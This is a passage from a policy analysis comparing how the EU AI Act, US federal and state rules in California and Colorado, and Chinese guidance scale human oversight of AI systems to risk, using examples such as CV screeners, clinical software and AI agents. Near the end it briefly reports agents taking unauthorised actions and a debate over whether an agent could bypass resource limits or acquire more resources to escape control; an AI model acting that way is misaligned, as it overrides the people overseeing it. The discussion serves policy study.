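Annex III expressly covers tools that filter job applications, including by screening CVs (Addleshaw Goddard, *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*). A tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs will usually be high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision, because the test is whether the tool materially influences employment decisions (Angene 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*).

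Before selling the tool, the software company, as the provider, must design how people will oversee it and decide which measures to leave to the employer. The company might show recruiters which parts of a CV affected the score, warn them that the tool handles career breaks poorly, and let them restore a rejected applicant. It might also instruct the employer to check a sample of rejections.

As the deployer, the employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to trained recruiters with the authority to overrule the ranking. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system. If the tool appears to discriminate, for example against older applicants, the employer must stop using it and report the problem.

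Article 14 doesn't say which applications the recruiter must read for oversight to be commensurate with the risk. Suppose 2,000 people apply and the recruiter reads only the tool's top 50. A human then chooses everyone who gets a job, but nobody checks the other 1,950 decisions, where most wrongful rejections would be. Reading all 1,950 applications at three minutes each would take about 98 hours, while reading a random sample of 100 would take five. If the tool had wrongly rejected 2 percent of the 1,950, or 39 people, the sample would contain about two of them on average. That might be enough to reveal a fault in the tool, but most of the 39 would still be rejected unless the employer then rechecked the rest.

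The division of duties changes if the employer builds the screener itself. Data Protection Report cites creating an agent to sift CVs as one way an organisation can take on a provider's obligations. An employer that configures a general-purpose assistant to do this could therefore have to meet both sets of duties, even though it may know much less about the underlying model than a specialist provider would.

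The assistant's maker may also have to meet the rules for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable can count as high-risk if the provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. For example, the provider can't rely on terms of service that forbid using the system for recruitment if its advertising promotes that use.

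### The delay

The oversight duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

Officially, the delay was needed because standards were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise companies. The regulation's preamble states that keeping the original date would have raised costs significantly and jeopardised effective application of the rules. Companies might also have built their systems around one reading of the law before a standard or an authority adopted another. The law firm William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* calls the Commission's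 justification "defensible on its own terms", but says the delay sends companies a mixed signal.

The timing of the oversight standard supports this argument, because the draft appeared five days after Article 14 was originally due to apply to CV screeners. A provider trying to comply on time would have had to decide what "commensurate" meant without a finished standard or Commission guidelines on the requirement.

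The argument for delay is weaker for Article 26, because an employer doesn't need a technical standard to give a recruiter training and the authority to overrule a ranking. Legislators could have kept the original date for that duty and postponed only the design requirements, although deployers would then have had to oversee some systems that lacked the necessary controls.

The delay also leaves the people these systems assess with less protection. Most people who apply for a job or a loan in 2027 will do so before the Act's oversight duties take effect. Other laws still apply, including the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions, but they don't require providers to build the means of oversight into their systems.

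Some effects of the delay could last much longer than the delay itself. The high-risk duties generally don't apply to a system already on the market before the new dates unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so if a company lawfully sells one unit of its CV screener in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting Article 14. Postponing the deadline by 16 months allows 16 more months of new products to qualify. It also gives companies a reason to launch early and put off redesigns, even those that would make a system safer. Frequent software updates may end many of these exemptions, depending on which changes authorities consider significant. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if exempt until then.

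In November 2026, civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Article 14 has not yet been enforced, and under the new timetable no authority can decide before December 2027 whether a provider's oversight measures are commensurate. Because of the exemption for older systems, the first cases will probably concern products that companies launch or substantially redesign after that date.

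## How does the United States match human involvement to risk?

The United States has no general federal law that sorts private uses of AI into risk tiers. How much human involvement a system needs depends on who uses it, for what purpose and in which state. Federal agencies follow one government-wide scheme for their own AI, regulators in fields such as medicine apply older laws to AI, and a few states have rules on automated decisions about people. A company covered by none of these rules may have no AI-specific duty to supervise its system, although general laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply.

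### The federal government's own AI

The Office of Management and Budget, part of the Executive Office of the President, issued the government-wide scheme, memorandum M-25-21, in April 2025. It covers AI that agencies develop, buy or use, except AI in national security systems. Its minimum practices don't bind the intelligence agencies.

The memorandum has a single stricter tier, high-impact AI. A use belongs there if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect in one of six areas:

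- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, such as classified information

It also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for their actions. These include traffic control, patient diagnosis, facial recognition by police, risk assessments of asylum seekers, decisions on federal benefits and screening of applicants for federal jobs. An agency official can rebut the presumption in writing.

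A use can be high-impact even if a person signs off on every decision, though it might not be if that person exercises their own judgment. Suppose an AI tool scores applications for a federal loan. If the loan officer nearly always follows the score, the score is a principal basis for the decision, even if the officer signs every letter. If the officer treats the score as one piece of evidence among ten and often departs from it, the use may not be high-impact. The memorandum doesn't specify how much weight an output must carry to be a principal basis, and an officer may not know how much a score has influenced them.

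M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum that divided risky uses into "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI and set extra practices for the second group, such as notifying people of adverse decisions. The new memorandum merged the two groups and set one list of practices for both.

Under that list, agencies must:

- test the system before deploying it
- complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review
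- monitor the system for adverse impacts, with periodic human review where feasible
- train and assess the people who operate it
- ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases"
- give people affected by its decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- offer users and the public a way to give feedback, where appropriate

Overseeing individual outputs is therefore only one of the roles M-25-21 gives people, who also check the system as a whole and hear appeals. The EU's Article 14 doesn't provide for appeals, but it is much more specific about what the overseer must be able to do. M-25-21 mostly leaves agencies to decide what "suitable" oversight means. It doesn't require a person to approve each output, and it gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act too quickly to wait for approval if it is to prevent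 harm.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they follow these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply unless it is a limited pilot or has a waiver. Federal agencies came under this oversight duty 20 months before Article 14 first applies to anyone. But the American duty covers only the government, while Article 14 will also cover private employers, banks and schools.

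### Medical software that a clinician can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and applies the strictest controls to Class III. Some software is exempt from device regulation because a clinician can check its reasoning.

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision support software isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional rather than advise patients directly. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't have to rely primarily on them. A program that suggests a blood pressure drug and shows the guideline and patient data behind the suggestion could qualify. A program that gives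 only a risk score from a model nobody can inspect probably could not, even if a doctor reads every score.

The last condition depends on what the software allows clinicians to do, so a hurried doctor could accept every suggestion without opening the explanation and the software would still be exempt. The FDA's guidance partly addresses this problem by treating software for time-critical decisions as a device, since a clinician in an emergency has little time to review the reasoning.

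Until January 2026, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a range of options. Under its new guidance, it generally doesn't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software therefore doesn't have to add bad alternatives to a correct one. But the clinician's review becomes more important, because a single recommendation doesn't prompt them to compare options.

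Software that the FDA regulates as a medical device doesn't necessarily need a human in the loop. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines images of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The supporting study covered 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The FDA accepted evidence that the software worked instead of requiring a specialist to check each result, which a rule requiring human approval would not allow.

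### Weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

For autonomous weapons, M-25-21 refers agencies to the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which the department reissued in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no fixed level and doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A commander might exercise the judgment earlier, by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon that then finds individual targets itself.

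The directive distinguishes between weapons mainly by whether they need senior approval. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action once someone activates it. Senior officials must generally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected, doesn't need this approval but must still be tested.

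Some autonomous weapons are also exempt, such as a supervised system that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles. Nobody could approve each shot in time, but an operator can stop the system, and its targets are missiles rather than people. The exemption therefore reflects both the lower risk to human life and the limits of human speed.

Selecting a target can involve very different amounts of judgment. An operator can select one vehicle after watching it for an hour, or select 50 targets by accepting a list from software. Accepting the list may take little more than a click, yet the weapon that then fires could still count as semi-autonomous.

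### California: a capable reviewer takes the tool out

From 1 January 2027, California's regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) apply to significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They bind only businesses above certain thresholds, such as having about $28 million in annual revenue or handling the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households.

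Whether a tool is covered depends on human involvement in the decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a tool counts as ADMT only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

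These conditions closely resemble the EU's requirements that overseers have competence, training and authority. However, an EU employer that uses a high-risk system must provide such a person in addition to meeting all its other duties, whereas a Californian employer that provides one has no ADMT duties for that decision.

If the tool is covered, the business must notify people before using it, explain on request how the tool reached its output, and let them opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. In effect, a business can avoid these duties by involving a capable person in every decision.

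In hiring and admissions, a business need not offer the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess an applicant's ability to perform and the tool does not unlawfully discriminate. A rejected job applicant in California may therefore have no right to a human decision before or after the rejection.

### What became of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado became the first state to adopt a comprehensive AI law in May 2024, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). The law, which never took effect, would have come closer to the EU's approach by requiring reasonable care from developers and deployers of high-risk AI, as well as risk management programmes and impact assessments.

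Colorado legislators first postponed the state's original AI law from February to June 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in court, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May. The Senate passed the final version 34 to 1, according to the bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

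The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, notes that it omits the mandatory risk management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. Its main remaining duties are to tell people about automated decisions and to let them contest bad outcomes.

The law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. The output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. The law excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review, as well as spreadsheets that require human analysis and don't use machine learning.

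Unlike in California, a tool can be covered even when a capable person makes the decision. The main question for the attorney general, who must issue detailed rules by 1 January, was how much that person must contribute for the tool to fall outside the law. In the August notice accompanying the draft rules, the attorney general set out two standards and asked the public which to adopt, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Under the first, an output would be de minimis (too minor for the law to apply) only if it was trifling or incidental, so a recommendation that slightly influenced the decision would probably be covered. Under the second, an output would be de minimis if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role.

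Industry wanted a higher threshold. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, pointed to California's test, under which the tool must replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked for stronger rules. The attorney general's interim draft of 6 October adopted the second standard, which brings Colorado's threshold closer to California's but keeps it lower.

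That draft also guards against human review in name only. It presumes that a tool's output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. A company can rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A good reviewer and a good tool will often agree, so the presumption would apply most often where both are working well.

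Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, but only the company has the records that could show what the reviewer looked at. Even an honest reviewer who saw the score first can't easily tell whether it changed their conclusion. Without the presumption, an applicant or the attorney general would have to prove what was in the reviewer's mind. Companies could more easily rebut the presumption by having reviewers record a judgment before they see the score.

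When a covered tool contributes to an adverse outcome, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also require the company to describe the role of any human reviewer. In one of the draft's examples, an employer tells a rejected candidate that an automated score counted as much as the interviewers' scores.

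The person can then request "meaningful human review". The law requires the reviewer to be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. That last condition goes further than Article 14, which requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. But the company has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only after the harm has occurred, so someone whom a landlord wrongly rejected may win the review after another tenant has moved in.

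The law also exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees. It largely exempts healthcare providers covered by federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. A hospital in Colorado could therefore use decision support software that is exempt from the FDA's device rules and from most of the state's rules. The clinician would then be the main safeguard.

### Federal pressure on state laws

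President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, he signed an executive order against them, and the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them in court. The White House followed with a legislative proposal in March 2026. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and as of June neither Congress nor a court had overridden the states, according to a guide to Colorado's law from the vendor GLACIS (2026). In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still described California's and Colorado's rules as taking effect on 1 January.

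Federal pressure may have influenced states in other ways. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the rewrite to wider concern about overregulation, and cites the administration's campaign and the EU's decision to delay its own AI Act as signs of that concern. Skadden suggests that opposition from industry and the administration may be influencing at least some states. The lawsuit and business lobbying pushed in the same direction, so it is hard to tell how much the federal campaign mattered.

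Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. Unless the outgoing Congress acts first, a federal law that overrides state laws will need their support as well as Trump's signature. In return, they could demand national protections, possibly including rules on human oversight. Meanwhile, state laws remain at risk in court. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay even Colorado's new law.

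### A human can take a system out of regulation

American rules often leave an AI system unregulated if a human makes the decision, whereas the EU's AI Act requires those who build and use the system to ensure human oversight. The earlier example of an employer that uses an AI tool to rank 2,000 applications shows the difference.

| Employer | Recruiter reads only the tool's top 50 | Recruiter reads all 2,000 and decides independently |
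|---|---|---|
| US federal agency | Presumed high-impact, so the minimum practices apply | High-impact only if the ranking is still a principal basis for the decisions |
| Large company in California | Covered, because the tool rejects 1,950 people without human involvement | Not covered if the recruiter meets the three-part test |
| Company in Colorado | Covered, because the ranking determines who is rejected | Probably not covered under the October draft, if the recruiter's own analysis played a significantly larger role |
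| Company in a state without such rules | No AI-specific oversight duty | No AI-specific oversight duty |
| Company in the EU, once the high-risk duties apply | Usually high-risk, so the oversight duties apply | Usually still high-risk |

There is a reasonable case for the American approach. If a recruiter reads every application and decides independently, the tool does little that needs regulating, and the employer remains liable for discrimination. The exemption also gives companies an incentive to keep people involved, but in this example the incentive may be too small, because many employers would rather post a notice than read another 1,950 applications.

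The exemption has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the reviewer's role rather than on the tool's risk. A tool that wrongly rejects one good candidate in five can qualify for the exemption on the same terms as one that wrongly rejects one in a thousand, even though the first tool's reviewer has far more errors to catch.

Second, the exemption makes a bad reviewer harder to detect. A Californian company whose recruiter approves a tool's rankings without reading them doesn't qualify for the exemption, so it breaks the law if it doesn't notify applicants. But without a notice, applicants may never learn that the company used a tool, and so may not know they have grounds to complain. In the EU, the same company would have to tell applicants about the system and keep its logs, however carefully its recruiter reviewed the rankings.

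The EU has also used the American approach, since a company can avoid Article 22 of its privacy law by involving a person in the decision. The AI Act regulates many of the same decisions but doesn't let companies avoid its rules this way, while California's new rules still do.

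## How does China match human involvement to risk?

China's policy on AI agents sets the level of human involvement according to the decision an agent is about to make and the setting in which it works. Three government bodies set out this approach in the Implementation Opinions in May 2026. The Opinions create no enforceable duties, so companies' obligations depend on older rules and on standards still being drafted.

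### Which decisions belong to the user

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the Opinions on 8 May with the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the industry ministry. The first grading divides decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. In the translation by Geopolitechs, the agent must stay within what the user has authorised. Users also keep the right to know what the agent decides by itself and the final say over those decisions.

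When a decision is reserved, the human makes it, which is more involvement than approving a machine's proposal. An authorised decision looks like human-in-the-loop, but the Opinions don't specify whether the user must authorise each action or can authorise a whole class of actions once. For example, a user who allows an agent to pay any household bill under a set amount has authorised every such payment without seeing any of them. For decisions the agent makes alone, the user's final say implies something close to human-over-the-loop, because the user has to be able to step in or reverse the result.

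Products already on sale show how hard it can be to draw these boundaries. *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (周, 王 and 李, 2026), a Xinhua article on how Chinese firms use agents, describes a phone whose owner can ask for a car home at 6 p.m. The agent works out the destination, calls a ride service and picks the type of car and the route, without the owner opening an app. It seems safe to let the agent choose the route, but it is less clear whether it should be free to choose a more expensive car. The Opinions don't settle this, because they call for boundaries between the three classes without placing any particular decision in one. Geopolitechs lists payments, deleted files, emails to customers and loan approvals among the actions still in question. Singapore's IMDA is more specific, since it at least names the kinds of action that should make an agent stop.

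The user's final say is also of little use after an irreversible action. The user would need to exercise it beforehand, which would move such actions into the class that needs authorisation.

### Which settings get stricter control

The second grading depends on where the agent is used. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators decide which uses to permit, and they apply measures such as filing (registering the product with the authorities), testing and recall. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies to assess their own compliance and report information, and on platform rules and industry self-regulation.

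The Opinions don't list the sensitive sectors, but they support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, which suggests these are among them. Geopolitechs expects finance, energy, the courts and government approvals to face strict treatment too.

Grading risk by whole sectors is imprecise. In one district of Wuhan, according to 周 and colleagues, an agent drafts replies to residents' requests, sorts the requests and assigns them to staff. This is government work, but most mistakes would be minor, such as sending a complaint about a broken street lamp to the wrong desk. The Opinions list office work as an example of lower risk, yet an office agent with access to a company's payroll could do far more damage.

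The Opinions also don't explain how the two gradings combine. The most natural reading is that the setting determines how much the authorities check a product, while the type of decision determines how much the user is involved while it runs. A medical agent that passed its tests could then make many decisions without its user, while an untested office agent could need its user's approval before every payment. Filing, testing and recall all involve people, but none of them requires a person to oversee the system while it runs, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to ensure for high-risk systems.

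This part of the Opinions also leaves a gap in sensitive sectors, where the person an agent affects is often not its user. If a hospital uses an agent to help plan treatment, the user with the final say is presumably the hospital or its doctor. The patient gets no comparable right, whereas Colorado's new law lets people contest some automated decisions about them.

### Policy guidance without legal force

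The document's official title includes the word 意见 ("opinions"), and the text contains no effective date, penalties or rules on liability. Many of its provisions are requests for officials to "explore", "encourage" or "study" something. Filing, testing and recall are to follow existing laws, regulations and security standards, so an authority would need a power from outside the document to order a recall. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) describes the document as a measure for carrying out "AI+", the State Council's programme for spreading AI through the economy.

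Some summaries nevertheless describe the Opinions as binding from 15 July 2026. According to Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), separate measures on human-like AI services took effect on that date. The mistake may arise because commentators often discuss the two together. For example, Zhao's *China's new AI rules* groups both with the country's AI ethics rules as developments of July 2026, though the ethics rules date from April and the Opinions from May.

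Guidance from three powerful bodies can still change what organisations do. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer cited in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, thinks the Opinions are aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and the big platforms, and give them rules for pilots, testing and rollout. A state-owned bank has good reason to follow such a document whether or not anyone can fine it, and more reason than a small private developer has.

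Agents also have to comply with older laws that don't mention them. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) explains that an agent that recommends or generates content already falls under the rules for those activities. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI regulation, explains that providers of recommendation algorithms must file them and carry out a security assessment if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Because this threshold is based on influence over the public, a news feed can face stricter checks under these rules than an agent that manages one person's money.

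### From guidance to duties

Mandatory national standards are the most direct way to turn the Opinions into obligations. On 27 June 2026 the national standards body, 国家标准委 (2026), commissioned one on basic security requirements for agent applications. The CAC is responsible for it, and the drafters include China Mobile and the national cybersecurity emergency centre. They have 18 months, until late December 2027, a few weeks after the EU's oversight duties for Annex III systems are due to apply. The notice gives only a title, so it is too early to tell whether the standard will require human approval for anything.

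China also uses sector rules. On 6 November, the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearables that come with an agent installed. *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026), Xinhua's report on the notice, lists risk assessments and changes to the network access tests for telecoms equipment. Before a company upgrades the agent on devices already in use, it must prepare a plan, have experts evaluate it and seek comments. This addresses a weakness in any system of advance testing, because an update can give an agent untested abilities. The notice also promotes a scheme in which app developers declare whether they consent to agents operating their apps. This gives developers a say alongside the user, but over access rather than individual actions.

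Legislation could go further. The State Council's plan for 2026 calls for faster work on AI laws, according to China Policy. In July the CAC published a draft revision of the main regulation on internet services, which would bind companies. In a report by the state broadcaster, 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), the legal scholar Wang Limei counts agents among the forms internet services now take. If the final text follows that view, agent providers would need approval to operate, and those able to sway the public would need a security assessment.

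Most of the documents issued since May are less binding. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* records guidelines issued on 1 July for organisations that deploy or use agents. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the series they belong to as practical guidance rather than binding regulation. In late July the committee opened a consultation on a draft standard for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools. It recommends safeguards such as identity checks and access controls, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026).

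Industry has begun to write its own rules for the lower tier. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports a July pact on agents and personal data, and a broader convention followed on 4 November. A federation of internet bodies organised the convention, which Tencent, Ant, Alibaba and Douyin drafted with a government think tank. 财经网's *中国信通院、腾讯、蚂蚁、阿里、抖音等共同起草发布智能体发展自律公约* (2026), a business news report, presents it as carrying out the Opinions' call for self-regulation. The convention's eight commitments include better security, governance and protection of users' rights, but also faster adoption of agents across industry, which companies may find easier to measure.

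### A second review for highly autonomous systems

China's ethics rules involve people earlier, while a system is still in research or development. The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued them on a trial basis in April 2026. They apply to AI work that may pose ethical risks, for example to human dignity, public order, or life and health. Universities, companies and other institutions that do such work must set up an ethics committee, and can use an outside review centre if they lack the capacity.

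China requires more review for riskier projects. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, two committee members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. If they disagree, have doubts or reach a negative view, the project moves to the general procedure, which needs at least five members and normally takes up to 30 days. This is a sensible safeguard against classifying a project's risk too low, because one reviewer's doubt brings in more people.

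Some projects then need a second review by experts whom the authorities convene. Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities* gives the three kinds on the current list:

- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly influence behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise society or guide its thinking
- highly autonomous decision systems used where there are risks to safety or health

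The experts check whether the first review was compliant and reasonable, and the committee makes the final decision based on their opinion. Follow-up reviews then generally happen at least every six months, compared with every 12 months for other projects. The committee can suspend or end a project if its risks change.

Autonomy alone doesn't trigger the second review. An agent that adjusts patients' medication by itself would probably need it, but an agent that refuses loans by itself probably wouldn't, although a refusal can do serious harm and the EU counts credit among its high-risk uses. The Chinese list sets no threshold for "highly autonomous", so a developer might try to avoid the second review by having a person approve the output. Whether that works would depend on how closely the experts and committees examine what that person does.

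For every project, the committee must consider whether users can control, guide and intervene in the system's basic operation. This is the nearest Chinese counterpart to Article 14, but it is only one part of a broad ethical judgment that also covers matters such as fairness and social value. It doesn't require the organisation that later uses the system to assign anyone to oversee it.

The second review may not be required if a system already goes through another filing or approval that covers ethics, according to *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Services that can influence public opinion already have such filings, so the second review will probably matter most for autonomous and human-machine systems. SESEC also notes that the rules have no penalties of their own and rely on existing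 laws. It regards the list as a trigger for extra review rather than a formal classification like the EU's.

The authorities are still learning how to run these reviews. A pilot in selected cities was scheduled from 1 June to 30 November 2026, in which provincial authorities were due to hold at least three expert reviews. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* reports that the lessons will be used to update the list. Three reviews could expose problems with the procedure but are too few to show whether the list covers the right systems.

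### Scale as a risk factor, and AI in government offices

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, is voluntary guidance for AI in general. It grades risk by the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Singapore's grid doesn't list scale as a separate factor, but including it could change the rating of everyday products in particular. 周 and colleagues report that Chinese AI apps had 499 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, and an error that costs each user of a popular assistant a small sum could add up to a large loss. The Opinions would probably still treat that assistant as lower-risk if setting were the only criterion, but they also mention potential impact, which could include the number of users.

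However, requiring more human approval is a poor way to reduce risk that comes from scale. Nobody can review hundreds of millions of small decisions, and asking each user to approve their own would produce the approval fatigue described earlier. Testing before release and monitoring for repeated errors would reduce the risk more.

Government offices have separate guidance on large models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The CAC offers it as a "basic reference" for departments at all levels, according to CSET's translation, *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*. The models are meant to assist staff, help with decisions and generate "reference" replies to questions from the public. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the guidance as a warning against careless adoption, and notes that it urges lower levels of government to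 use the same systems as those above them. Shared systems are easier to check centrally, but a fault in one affects every office that uses it.

The word "assist" is ambiguous here, as it is in the Opinions, which use it for agents that help with administrative approvals and court cases. It covers an official who reads the file and then consults the model, but on paper it also covers one who signs 200 of its drafts a day. American federal policy partly avoids this ambiguity with its "principal basis" test.

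### Deploying first and governing along the way

Geopolitechs sums up China's approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". Officials treat adoption as a goal in itself. The State Council wants agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach an adoption rate above 70 percent by 2027, and its "AI+" plan, 国务院 (2025), raises the target to 90 percent by 2030. In its Q&A, the CAC acknowledges that agents' autonomy and wide permissions have led to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. It wants to pursue development and security together because it believes each supports the other.

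A reasonable argument for this is that regulators who have watched agents at work know more about which decisions need a person than regulators who write the rules beforehand. In the newsletter Sinocism's version, the Opinions also tell officials to begin with easier uses, so early mistakes should do less harm. Wang adds that agents change quickly, and favours narrow laws against typical risks, followed by legislation that consolidates what those laws have in common.

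Many Chinese experts also doubt the more catastrophic scenarios. According to Geopolitechs, they think an agent could run out of control only if it had unlimited resources and permissions, which people can prevent with computing quotas, spending ceilings, access limits and a way to shut it down. American experts who worry about such scenarios answer that an agent might bypass its limits, or earn or buy more resources in online markets. The disagreement is largely about whether the limits will hold. If they do, they protect people without requiring anyone's attention, as in Terminal 3's payroll system. But an agent with limited resources can still do harm, for example by leaking a file it is allowed to read, which a spending ceiling doesn't prevent.

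The timetable is harder to defend, because the first mandatory security standard for agents is due at the end of 2027, by which time the 70 percent target should already have been met. Adoption is already rising quickly. 周 and colleagues cite survey data showing that the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3 percent at the end of 2024 to 40.3 percent in the first half of 2026. By the end of 2027, many companies will have built their work around agents that weren't designed to meet the standard, which will make strict approval requirements harder to introduce.

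Companies' caution may slow the adoption of agents in the meantime. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher whom 周 and colleagues interviewed, says agents are still too unreliable on long tasks for core business processes, and that security risks are holding back wider use. This gives regulators some time, but it will run out as agents improve, and people are least likely to check the more reliable ones.

The University of Hong Kong's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026), a note, contrasts China's top-down approach with Singapore's bottom-up one. This contrast is accurate for sensitive sectors, where Chinese regulators are to decide what agents may do. The two countries are more alike in how they treat ordinary office agents, because in both, companies largely judge their own risk and no regulator has yet told them which actions a person must approve.

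## Who draws the tiers, and who places a system in one?

Grading oversight by risk takes two decisions, and different people may make them. Someone has to draw the tiers, for example by ruling that software for selecting job applicants is high-risk. Someone then has to assign each system to a tier, for example by judging whether a program that only sorts applications by vacancy is selecting applicants. A strict list of high-risk uses protects few people if companies can easily place their products outside it, and if the list is badly drawn, even an honest company will give its product the wrong level of oversight.

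| Rules | Who draws the tiers | Who assigns a system to one | Who can overrule the assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, uses listed in Annex III | Parliament and the Council wrote the list; the Commission can amend it | The provider | A market surveillance authority |
| US federal agencies | The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Officials of the agency that uses the AI | The agency's chief AI officer |
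| China, AI agents | Three central government bodies outlined two broad classes | Regulators in sensitive sectors, companies elsewhere | The Opinions don't specify |
| Singapore | Each organisation, using factors that IMDA suggests | The same organisation | Nobody in general, though MAS supervises financial firms |

When the boundary between tiers is vague, whoever places a system in a tier also helps draw the boundary. OMB did not specify how much weight an output must carry to be "a principal basis" for a decision, so an official who applies this test to a benefits tool decides part of what the test means.

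### Changing the EU's list

The EU's legislators wrote the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, and the European Commission treats it as exhaustive in its draft guidelines. An unlisted use is therefore not high-risk under Annex III, however harmful it is.

The European Commission can fill such gaps by delegated act, a form of secondary law that avoids the full legislative procedure. According to the general part of its guidelines, the Commission can add uses, amend or remove existing ones, and change the conditions under which a listed system is exempt. The AI Act also provides for a yearly review of the list.

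Under the Act as amended by the European Union's Digital Omnibus, either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months of receiving it, extend that period by another three months, or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. A new high-risk use therefore takes at least three months to join the list after the Commission has settled on it, unless both Parliament and the Council agree sooner.

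### How a provider exempts a listed system

A provider whose system has a listed use can place it outside the high-risk tier under Article 6(3), unless the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it needn't involve prediction or judgment.

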